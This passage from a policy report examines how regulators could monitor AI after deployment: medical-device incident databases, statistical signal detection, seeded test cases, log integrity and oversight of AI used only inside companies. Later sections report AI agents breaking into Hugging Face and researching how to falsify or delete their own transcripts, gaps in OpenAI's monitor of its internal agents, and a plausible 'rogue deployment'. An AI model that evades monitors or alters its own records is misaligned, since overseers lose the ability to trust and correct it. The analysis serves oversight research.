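US rules for medical devices and automated driving show two other ways of designing such a duty:

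| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| FDA, manufacturers | Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
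| FDA, hospitals | Hospital or nursing home | A death or serious injury; malfunctions are optional | 10 working days |
| NHTSA, automated driving | Manufacturer or operator | A crash with the system switched on at any time in the last 30 seconds | 5 days if serious; monthly for most minor crashes |

The NHTSA row follows the agency's crash reporting order as amended in June 2025. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist.

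Under NHTSA's rule, a driving company must report a crash if its system was on, whether or not the software was to blame. This applies even if another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. Many reports therefore reveal no fault in the automation, but the company has less room to argue that an incident need not be reported. Article 73 makes that argument much easier. If a bleed detector and the radiologist both miss a bleed, for example, the vendor can say that the radiologist was responsible for the diagnosis. A rule closer to NHTSA's would require a report whenever the software passed a scan as clear and the patient needed emergency surgery for a bleed within a week, whoever was at fault.

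Short deadlines do not ensure that reports are truthful. Cruise had one day to report its 2023 crash and met the deadline, but its report left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic study of the database's reports on AI devices. They identified 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through its most common route and found 943 reports on them from 2010 to 2023.

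Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, mostly of misidentifications. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a smartphone app and has 275 reports, mostly of incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the four most-reported product codes (each code covers one type of device) add up to 776 reports, or 82%.

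On either figure, the great majority of AI devices have few reports or none. That could mean they are safe, that few people use them, or that nobody recognises their failures. The two products with the most reports may be unusually bad, or their makers may report more diligently.

Many of the reports also lack basic facts:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices generally |
|---|---|---|
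| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's raw counts for the second row, 610 of 943, come to 65%, still well above 43%.) The missing locations matter more for AI than for most devices, because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Manufacturers sometimes cannot fill the gaps even when they try. In one case, DarioHealth recorded that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

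### Why the form suits AI badly

The form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Of the 943 reports, 857 describe malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and in both reports the family said or suggested that the device had nothing to do with the death.

An injury report can be just as misleading. HeartFlow reported an injury after its analysis of a patient's heart scan came back negative and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. Its investigation then found that one of its human analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. The report form has no field that would let a researcher separate human errors from software errors across hundreds of reports. Many of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were also users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A remote monitoring platform has only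 two reports, but both are of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Some AI failures are harder to find because they don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease, when the patient doesn't have it. That may not be an error, since one in five patients given that estimate should be free of the disease. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong with it. Someone who sees one patient at a time would not notice this pattern and so would have nothing to report. The same is true of software that works less well for one ethnic group.

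Useless software tends to go unreported too. If a triage tool doesn't help, doctors may ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer has a reason to tell the FDA.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device, and that they check whether similar patients get similar results. The American Hospital Association proposed that the FDA add fields for stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. These ideas would add information that MAUDE lacks, but a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about and would be describing its own product. A nurse who has seen one odd result cannot fill in a field about drift. She could more easily record the software version, its output and what turned out to be true.

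They would also like an independent investigation of each death or serious injury before anyone files a report. That would make the classifications more reliable, but it could take longer than the 30 days manufacturers now have. It would be safer to file the report on time and attach the investigator's finding later.

### Looking for a signal

Despite these faults, a collection of reports can show that one product attracts an unusual kind of complaint. Drug regulators have long used a simple calculation for this, the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose that an authority has these reports on scan-reading software:

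| | Missed finding | Other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other products | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The ratio compares the share of reports that describe a missed finding:

PRR = (30/200) / (100/2,000) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

Missed findings are three times as prominent among the reports on Product A as among those on its competitors. To see how much of this could be chance, the authority calculates the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

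√(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/100 − 1/2,000) ≈ 0.195

This gives a 95% range of about 2.0 to 4.4. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to look more closely at a ratio if it is at least 2, is based on at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests it isn't due to chance. Product A would easily meet these criteria.

But the ratio doesn't account for how many scans each product read, so it is not a rate of harm. If Product A read three million scans and the others read two million in total, Product A has one report of a missed finding per 100,000 scans and the others have five. Product A would then have the better record despite its alarming ratio, at least as far as reports can show. MAUDE has no figures on use, so Babic and colleagues decline to compare the safety of the products in it.

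A product's other failures can also hide a signal. If Product A starts to crash and hospitals file 400 reports about the crashes, missed findings fall from 30 of its 200 reports to 30 of 600. The ratio drops from 3 to 1, even though the software misses as many findings as before and now also crashes.

Publicity can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose a newspaper reports that Product A missed a bleed in a patient who died, and hospitals respond by filing 30 old cases they had not reported. Product A's share rises to 60 in 230 and the ratio to 5.2, with no change in the software. If the story instead prompts the other products' customers to check their own records, and they file 100 more missed findings, the others' share rises to 200 in 2,100 and the ratio falls to about 1.6. An authority can partly correct for this by sorting reports by event date instead of filing date, but 32% of the reports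 on AI devices in MAUDE have no event date.

An authority would do better to compare a scan reader with other scan readers, or with the previous version of the same product, than with all the other AI devices in MAUDE. Nearly two thirds of the reports in that broader group would concern microbes and blood sugar, so the scan reader would get a high ratio for missed bleeds simply because devices such as glucose monitors don't look for bleeds. Comparing versions is particularly useful for software because an update can reach every hospital at once, but it works only if reporters record the version.

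### Going to look for harm

Active surveillance shows how many people were exposed, which incident reports do not. The authority chooses the hospitals and defines the harm before it looks at any results. It then uses records to identify the patients the software assessed, follows them through their medical records or insurance claims, and compares them with similar patients whose scans were not read by any software.

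For a bleed detector, the harm might be that a patient goes home after a head scan and returns within seven days with a bleed that was visible on the first scan. If this happens to 12 of 20,000 patients at hospitals with the software and 6 of 20,000 at hospitals without it, the risk looks twice as high with the software. But the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.75 to 5.3, so the software might actually be protecting patients. With 80,000 patients on each side and the same rates, the range narrows to about 1.2 to 3.3, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

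A hospital the size of Geneva's would need more than nine years to scan 80,000 patients. Ten such hospitals could do it in a year, but the study would need about ten more hospitals without the software for comparison. The comparison could still be biased, because the hospitals that buy a bleed detector may treat the worst head injuries. Comparing each hospital with its own record before it installed the software would help reduce this bias.

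The United States has long been trying to build such a system for medical devices. GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers the effort up to mid-2024. Congress ordered the FDA to set up active surveillance of drugs in 2007 and extended the order to devices in 2012. The FDA published its vision for device surveillance in 2013. In 2016 it gave a grant to a partnership of government and the device industry, which set up a coordinating centre called NESTcc to organise a network of hospitals and other data sources. The network's computing infrastructure was ready in 2021, and by March 2024 it had 19 members. None was a federal body, although NESTcc had approached the defence and veterans' departments.

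The FDA planned to begin with two types of device by December 2024, twelve years after the law, if it had the money. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, they were duodenoscopes, which doctors pass down the throat to examine the gut, and robotically assisted surgical devices. Neither type is software that interprets scans or predicts illness.

Despite the delay, the FDA considers passive reporting inadequate because reports are incomplete, late and too few. Officials told GAO that one of their two main difficulties was funding. The other was that health records and insurance claims often do not show which device a patient had, because hospitals make little use of the unique codes that identify devices. AI software makes this second problem worse, because a record that names the product is of limited use if it omits the version, and some records will not show that software analyzed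 the scan at all.

### ECRI's two programmes

ECRI, the American patient-safety organisation, started both a passive and an active programme for medical AI in 2026. On 25 August, ECRI (2026) announced that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors by AI. The network is a free and confidential service that has taken reports on medical devices since 1972. Hospitals and clinicians can report wrong outputs, malfunctions and near misses, including errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's specialists investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a safety risk.

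The network accepts a wider range of problems than the FDA requires anyone to report, including near misses, which can reveal a fault before it injures someone. But using the network is voluntary, so it shares the main weakness of passive reporting.

In a survey that ECRI published at the same time, 31% of 124 respondents had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Most respondents were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. If more than a third of people in such jobs cannot tell whether they have seen an error, many errors will never be reported. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, but the survey is too small to estimate how often AI harms patients. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, programs that listen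 to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. The FDA generally does not regulate these as medical devices, so their mistakes would rarely appear in MAUDE.

The active programme is a contract from the FDA's device centre to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI announced it on 3 December 2026, two weeks after its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described it at a conference. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names at the conference, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said that the reporting network had begun to receive reports about AI.

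American hospitals will join a Clinical AI Advisory Group and supply 12 months of data from devices in use. ECRI will also test some devices in its own laboratory, according to *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site. The results will go into a public online tool with dashboards for regulators, manufacturers and hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that ECRI will publish independent evaluation reports and recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the last hospitals start supplying data that month, they will finish in about March 2028.

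This may be the most important American attempt so far to monitor medical AI in use, because it could count both failures and patients. ECRI can also compare hospitals' reports to its network with their data. But the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and the volunteer hospitals can follow only some of them for a year. These hospitals probably also have better staff and computer systems than others, so AI may perform better there. ECRI could reduce this bias by deliberately recruiting small and rural hospitals and paying for the staff time that data collection requires.

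A year of data is long enough to count missed bleeds, which usually come to light within days, but too short to count many of the cancers that software misses on a mammogram. A public dashboard could also mislead readers if it ranked products without adjusting for differences in their patients. Product A might look worse than Product B only because its hospitals see more subdural bleeds, which are harder to detect.

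### Harm without an incident

A missed bleed has a date, a patient and a scan that someone can examine again. A chatbot user, by contrast, may become more isolated or more convinced of a delusion over hundreds of conversations, none of which looks like an incident. The user may not think anything is wrong and is unlikely to file a report.

The best-known figures on this come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The company gave the same percentage for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures greatly.

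OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these estimates. No outsider could have produced them, and they revealed a scale that incident reports never would have. They still leave a lot unknown, starting with the classifier, the automated system that decides which conversations show the signs. Suppose that it detects 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If the true share is 0.05%, it will flag

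0.9 × 0.05% + 0.001 × 99.95% ≈ 0.145%

or about 0.15%, and two thirds of the flagged users will be false alarms. If instead it never raises a false alarm but misses half the users at risk, the same 0.15% means a true share of 0.30%. Depending on the classifier, OpenAI's figure could therefore correspond to 400,000 people or to 2.4 million. An authority needs both error rates to choose between them, and it needs them separately for teenagers and for each major language.

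The denominator is just as important. A weekly figure does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people appeared every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total is somewhere in between, and only the provider can count it. Weekly users also include people who ask one question about a recipe, so the share could be far higher among those who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day. Some people have several accounts and some families share one, so the number of accounts may not match the number of people.

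Even a perfect count of the users who mention suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT would not show that it had harmed anyone. About one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, including many who never use a chatbot. Some of those who use one every day will mention these thoughts to it. The conversation may make them feel worse, or it may persuade them to call a friend. The figure measures how many people in apparent danger are using ChatGPT, which is a good reason to examine its replies closely.

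The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harmful effects of companion-like chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC also asked how they make money from users' engagement, which could give them a reason to overlook harm.

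Ordering seven companies to answer questions is a big improvement on waiting for each to publish what it likes. But such an order produces answers from one period, not a regular series of figures. If each company uses its own definition of harm and classifier, the FTC still cannot tell which chatbot is the most dangerous.

An authority could find out whether a particular version does harm by requiring the provider to measure signs of distress in its A/B tests. Since the provider chooses at random who gets the new version, the two groups should otherwise be alike. With a million users in each group and 0.15% of them showing signs of distress at the start, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.011 percentage points, so a rise to 0.18% would be easy to detect.

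Such a test would still count conversations about suicide, not suicide attempts. A version that made people more willing to talk about their suicidal thoughts would look worse, even if talking helped them. The provider would therefore also have to survey a sample of consenting users from both groups some weeks later, with questionnaires that clinicians already use.

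## Checking that the monitoring catches what it should

A figure such as OpenAI's count of users at risk is hard to interpret without the error rates of the classifier that produced it. An authority can check a monitor's false alarms by reading the cases it flagged. Misses are harder to measure, because nobody has a list of them. The authority can estimate them by planting its own cases and counting how many the monitor finds, or by comparing the monitor's findings with those of an independent search.

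### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that someone places among real ones. Suppose that a chatbot provider has a monitor that searches conversations for unsafe medical advice. The authority adds 100 recorded conversations that doctors have judged unsafe, without telling the monitoring team which ones they are, and the monitor flags 70. Its estimated sensitivity p is 70%. With n = 100 cases and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

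(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

or roughly 60% to 78%. With 400 seeded cases and the same hit rate, it would narrow to 65–74%.

The authority can use the share of seeded unsafe conversations that the monitor caught to correct the monitor's count of real ones. If the monitor caught 70% of the seeded conversations and found 140 real conversations with unsafe advice, the true number is probably about 140 / 0.7 = 200. Adding harmless conversations to the seeded set lets the authority measure the false-alarm rate as well.

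Airports have used seeded cases for years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto 1–4% of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Under EU rules, an officer who finds too few must have extra training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million of these projections, which 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. About 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores came from real differences between them and the rest from chance. This held only if the images were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them on average. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability should rise to

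kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so 400 projections would give 0.9, about the level the researchers recommend when a score has consequences for the person tested. The number needed for AI monitors will depend on how much they differ from one another, but a regulator that wants to penalise a provider for a poor monitor should probably plan for hundreds of seeded cases.

The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past 474 of the officers. Officers' scores on the projected images predicted how well they did in these tests. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. The airport's results are good evidence that seeded cases can be used to tell better monitors from worse ones, but they don't show that someone who finds 80% of the projected guns will also find 80% of the real ones.

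### Why seeded cases may be easier than real ones

A seeded case can look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a study in which 51 airport officers rated 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The officers judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unlikely scene. In interviews, some officers mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse as an unlikely scene. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. Officers at the airport normally found 88% of projected items, but they may have found some of them by noticing that the image looked fake.

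Seeded conversations can be too easy even if they look real. Doctors who write examples of unsafe advice tend to write obvious ones. Examples from past incidents have a similar bias, because someone has already found them. If the monitor catches 70% of obvious failures but only 30% of subtle ones, and half of the real failures are subtle, its true sensitivity is 50%. The 140 conversations it found then imply a total of 280, not the 200 estimated from obvious failures alone.

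Seeding can also change the performance it measures. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, which is one reason airports project images of threats that officers would otherwise almost never see. Human reviewers of AI incidents may also become more alert if they know some cases are seeded. That is useful, but their measured sensitivity may not last if the seeding stops.

To make the test harder, the authority can include borderline cases and failures found through patients' complaints or back-checks rather than by the monitor. It can ask reviewers to guess which cases were seeded, then discard the ones they recognise. It should also replace some cases regularly, as the airport studied by Buser and colleagues did with at least 10% of its images each year.

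Seeded cases can cause harm in live services. A seeded scan in an emergency queue would delay real patients, so a hospital should add it only to the later review of the software's errors. A seeded conversation about suicide could lead a provider to alert the emergency services. Someone outside the provider's monitoring team should therefore hold a sealed list of the seeded accounts and be able to stop the alert.

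### Estimating what two sources both miss

Seeded cases cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. The overlap between two separate lists of real incidents can be used to estimate how many incidents were missed, without that limit. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that a vendor reports 60 incidents with its bleed detector in a year and hospitals report 40, of which 12 appear on both lists. The vendor's list therefore contains 30% of the hospitals' incidents. If those are a fair sample of all incidents, the vendor reported about 30% of the total, which must then be

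60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 of the estimated 200 appear on neither. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 matches. The 95% interval for 12 out of 40 runs from 18% to 45%, so the total could be between about 130 and 330.

The method assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. Publicity breaks this assumption. Suppose there were 220 incidents and 20 of them made the news, so both the vendor and the hospitals reported them. Of the other 200, the vendor reported 40 and the hospitals 20, with four in common. The lists contain 60 and 40 incidents, with 24 in common, so the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The vendor seems to have reported 60% of incidents when it really reported 27%.

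An authority can reduce this bias by setting the publicised incidents aside. The remaining reports give 40 × 20 / 4 = 200, and adding back the 20 publicised incidents gives the correct total of 220. Severity causes the same problem even without publicity, since both sides are more likely to report a death than a near miss. The authority should therefore estimate serious and minor incidents separately if it has enough of each.

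Other errors make the total too high. If hospitals don't bother to report what they have already told the vendor, the overlap will be too small. Poor records have the same effect. If an analyst misses three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. Matching would be very difficult in the FDA's MAUDE database, where many reports on AI devices lack a place or a date.

A vendor could also cheat by copying the hospitals' reports. If it added the 28 hospital incidents it had missed, its list would grow to 88, the overlap would be 40, and the estimated total would be 88, so the vendor would appear to have reported everything. Both sides should therefore submit their lists before either sees the other's. Even then, the method can't count harm that neither side can notice, such as a patient's slightly longer wait.

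### Complete and unaltered records

Seeded cases and incident lists are of little use if the provider's records are incomplete or edited. An authority can check the records in several ways, but none covers everything.

| Check | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the log with bills or traffic counts | The log contains about as many events as an independent count | That the entries are true, or what any missing ones contained |
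| Chained hashes | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the authority received the latest code | That the entries were true and complete when the company wrote them |
| Deposit with a third party | What the company handed over, and when | That it handed over everything |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine was running a particular program | That the program works well, or that no other machine did part of the work |

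Bills are a good source for an independent count of requests, because a company that charges by use loses money on every request it fails to count. If customers' invoices cover 10 million requests and the log contains 9.9 million, 100,000 are missing. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, that missing 1% could include all 100 failures. The authority should get the invoices from the customers, since a provider could alter its own copies. A free chatbot has no invoices, so the authority would need traffic counts from the company that hosts it. These will match the log only roughly, because they measure the amount of data rather than the number of conversations.

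The company can also chain its log's fingerprints, or hashes, so that each new code depends on the previous one:

new code = hash(previous code + new record)

where + means joining the two pieces of text. If someone alters record 500, its code changes and so does every later one, so an authority that holds only the latest code can check the whole history. But the company can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last sent a code. If it sends one every hour instead of every day, it has less time to do so.

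The authority needs all the records to check a chain from the beginning, and these may include private conversations. A tree of hashes avoids this. The company combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The authority can then verify one conversation among a million with about 20 hashes and without reading the others.

Depositing a copy of the records with a third party protects them if the company loses or deletes its own. The company can encrypt the copy and give the authority the key, so that the third party can't read it. A deposit would also help investigators who don't know which records they are missing. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR pointed out in its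 second report to OpenAI that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI then invited the team back to work with a fuller set. This reflects well on OpenAI, but investigators shouldn't have to depend on the company to fill such a gap.

In hardware attestation, a security chip in the server calculates a hash of the software the machine loads and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The authority can then check that the machine started with the approved logging program or the declared version of a model. The authority has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protections of several such chips. It also needs an independent count of the machines, because a company could run the approved program on 90 servers and something else on another ten.

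AI agents may interfere with the record of their own activity. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents did extensive research on how to falsify or delete their transcripts. The program that writes the log should therefore run where the agent cannot reach it, and the authority should have someone test whether the agent can.

### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI let outsiders run a test of this kind in the summer of 2026. The company uses an AI model to review what its internal agents do and alert people to signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour the agents' developers did not intend. Such review is now common among the leading developers. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight by AI systems.

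*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, trying to find out how much of the agents' work the monitor covered and whether an agent could get around it. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

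The two researchers found several new weaknesses and estimated that between May and July the monitor missed roughly a tenth of the coding agents' traffic it should have checked. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the cause of that gap and fixed it during the exercise. In March, the company had said that less than 0.1% of this traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). That figure may have been right when OpenAI published it, since it covers an earlier period, but anyone who still relied on it in June would probably have been badly misled.

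OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR has not checked the fixes. The review covered the monitoring only as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

This was far deeper access than an outsider can get by testing a product, and METR presents it as a pilot for such access, not as full public transparency. The terms still favoured OpenAI. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, but the leaders of METR and Redwood received only a 38-page redacted version. The public got a short summary, from which OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive. METR stands by every finding in the summary, but it had no automatic right to describe what OpenAI had removed. METR also could not check,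 with the access it had, whether an agent had ever exploited a gap in the monitor's coverage.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed public description of a weakness could help an attacker or an agent exploit it. An authority could keep the details secret and still change the other conditions. It could receive the full report itself, decide on the redactions, and send the researchers back a few months later to repeat their attacks on the repaired system.

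Anthropic allowed a similar three-week exercise earlier in the year. METR (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed, and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's own risk report. Both exercises uncovered faults that the companies' staff had missed, which is a good reason to make such reviews routine.

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company tests its monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which are much like seeded cases, and audits current internal traffic. An authority could build on this by supplying some of the test cases and choosing a random sample of the traffic to audit.

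### Systems used only inside a company

METR's exercise concerned agents working inside OpenAI, where an authority's usual methods mostly fail. Outsiders have no account for running scripted tests. There are no customers, so the authority has no customer incident reports to compare with the company's list and no invoices to compare with its logs. It relies on what the company tells it and what an employee may disclose.

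These systems can also be riskier than products on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that companies often run them with fewer safeguards, sometimes use models trained to comply with any request, and may let the systems change code or start training runs. Staff can adjust a system every day without releasing a new version. Each change may be too small to report, even if the changes together make the system much more capable.

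The EU AI Act probably applies to AI systems that a company uses only internally, because it covers systems put into service for a company's own use and its exemption for scientific research is narrow. But under the EU's code of practice, a developer has to write a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly sees a general description of the company's safety procedures. Under New York's and California's laws, large developers have to submit only summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, once a quarter. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a review.

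A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let federal officials demand code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which companies to ask, and a company that releases nothing gives them no reason to ask. New York's law partly solves this by requiring large developers to register every two years. The register will identify the developers but not the systems they use internally.

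Companies have voluntarily disclosed some of the missing information. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will disclose misalignment and included six reports from the previous six months. The reports are useful case studies, but OpenAI chose them, and six reports can't show how often its agents misbehave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that internal agents at the four participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. No incident report would have given a regulator that assessment, but a company with more to hide could have declined to take part.

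*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* sets out several ways to make disclosure compulsory. The law could cover any internal system that does important work, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the right systems, but the company would decide whether a system fits the description. The law could instead apply once a system has used a certain amount of computing power. That is easier to verify, but it would include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

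A computing threshold also lets the authority compare the computing a company declares with the total it used. Suppose that a company's data centres did 100 units of computing in a quarter, that customers' use accounts for 60, and that the company declares 25 for training and 5 for internal agents. The remaining ten units may be failed experiments or idle machines, but the authority can ask the company to account for them. The authority would need to get the total from the electricity supplier or the owner of the data centre, since a company that hides a system could also understate its computing.

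Once a system is on the register, the paper's proposal for continuous logs and regular inspections is the most promising, because it doesn't depend on a release date or on the company's view of which changes matter. It is also the most expensive and needs inspectors who understand what they see. American nuclear plants already have inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a similar arrangement would need far fewer people than inspecting every hospital that uses AI. The inspectors could bring seeded cases and check the logs against codes they already hold.

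The paper also suggests requiring companies to send the evaluation data behind their quarterly summaries. This would cost less than stationing inspectors and would let officials recheck the company's conclusions, but they would still see only the tests the company chose to run.

Penalties could include fines in proportion to revenue, or a ban on releasing new products until the company's internal systems comply. A ban would probably worry a fast-growing company more than a fine. But an authority can only punish violations it discovers, and an employee may be the only person able to reveal a system that the company never registered. California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, while New York's does not. Neither law would protect an engineer on another team who reported an unregistered agent, so both should be extended to cover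 anyone who does.

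## Acting on a warning signal

Even when monitoring has passed all these checks, a signal justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that anything is wrong. People may suffer while an authority waits for certainty, but an authority that acts on every signal will keep switching off products that work. It therefore helps to decide beforehand who does what, and by when.

### From signal to remedy

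Suppose that the bleed detector's sensitivity across the 20 monitored hospitals falls from 84% in May to 74% in June. A reasonable timetable might look like this:

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | An analyst at the authority | 5 working days |
| Find the cause | An investigator who had no part in approving the product | 15 working days |
| Estimate who is exposed | The same investigator | 5 working days, alongside the search for the cause |
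| Choose a measure | A senior official, or a duty officer in an emergency | 2 working days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Check that it worked | A different analyst | After one month and again after six |

**Confirming the signal.** The analyst first checks for simple explanations, such as a hospital that sent the same file twice. The authority then requests a second sample. The monthly request covers only one scan in ten, so the authority can ask the hospitals for another tenth of June's scans without waiting for July. If sensitivity is about 74% again, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

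**Finding the cause.** The investigator has someone run the old and new versions of the software on stored scans from both months. The results might be:

| | May scans | June scans |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 84% | 83% |
| New version | 75% | 74% |

The update is the cause here, because the new version does worse on both months' scans. If both versions did worse on the June scans, the cause would more likely be the patients or scanners. If every rerun gave 84%, the investigator would look at how the hospitals had set up the software, or at the final reports used as ground truth. The vendor can help with the reruns but should not do them unobserved, since a small change to the alarm threshold could hide the problem.

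**Estimating exposure.** The vendor's list of updates may show that 120 hospitals, not just the 20 monitored ones, have been using the new version for six weeks. If they resemble Geneva's, each sees about 110 bleeds a month, so the update has caused about

120 × 110 × 1.5 × 0.10 ≈ 2,000

extra missed bleeds. Most of these patients probably just waited longer, since a radiologist still reads every scan. Running the old version on the scans that the new one passed would give each hospital a list of patients to look up first.

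**Choosing a measure.** The official has five main options:

| Measure | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users can guard against the fault, or the investigation is still going on | Staff may ignore it, especially after several false alarms |
| Correction | The cause is known and someone has tested the fix | The fix may bring new faults |
| Restriction | The fault affects only one use, version or group of patients | Deployers have to respect the limit |
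| Suspension | Serious harm is likely and cannot wait for an explanation | People lose the product's benefits too |
| Withdrawal | The provider cannot or will not fix the fault | Users may turn to something worse |

Suspending a faulty triage tool can do more harm than the fault itself. Under Thompson and colleagues' queueing assumptions, a tool with 74% sensitivity still saves the average patient with a bleed about 26 minutes compared with having no tool. The official should therefore order a return to the old version instead of switching the software off. The answer would be different if the software closed scans without a radiologist ever reading them.

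Restoring an earlier version is often the quickest way to fix a chatbot too. OpenAI took about a day to reverse its April 2025 update. The authority would still have to test the earlier version against a fixed standard.

The authority should check that a fix worked, because a useless fix can appear to work. Suppose that a sound product misses 10 bleeds in 100 on average but happened to miss 17 in June. It will probably miss about 10 in July whatever the vendor does. The authority can test the fix on June's stored scans, or have the vendor install it at half the hospitals first and compare the two halves. It should also keep the case open until no site is running the faulty version, because replacement can be slow, as it was with Epic's original sepsis model.

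### The false-alarm problem

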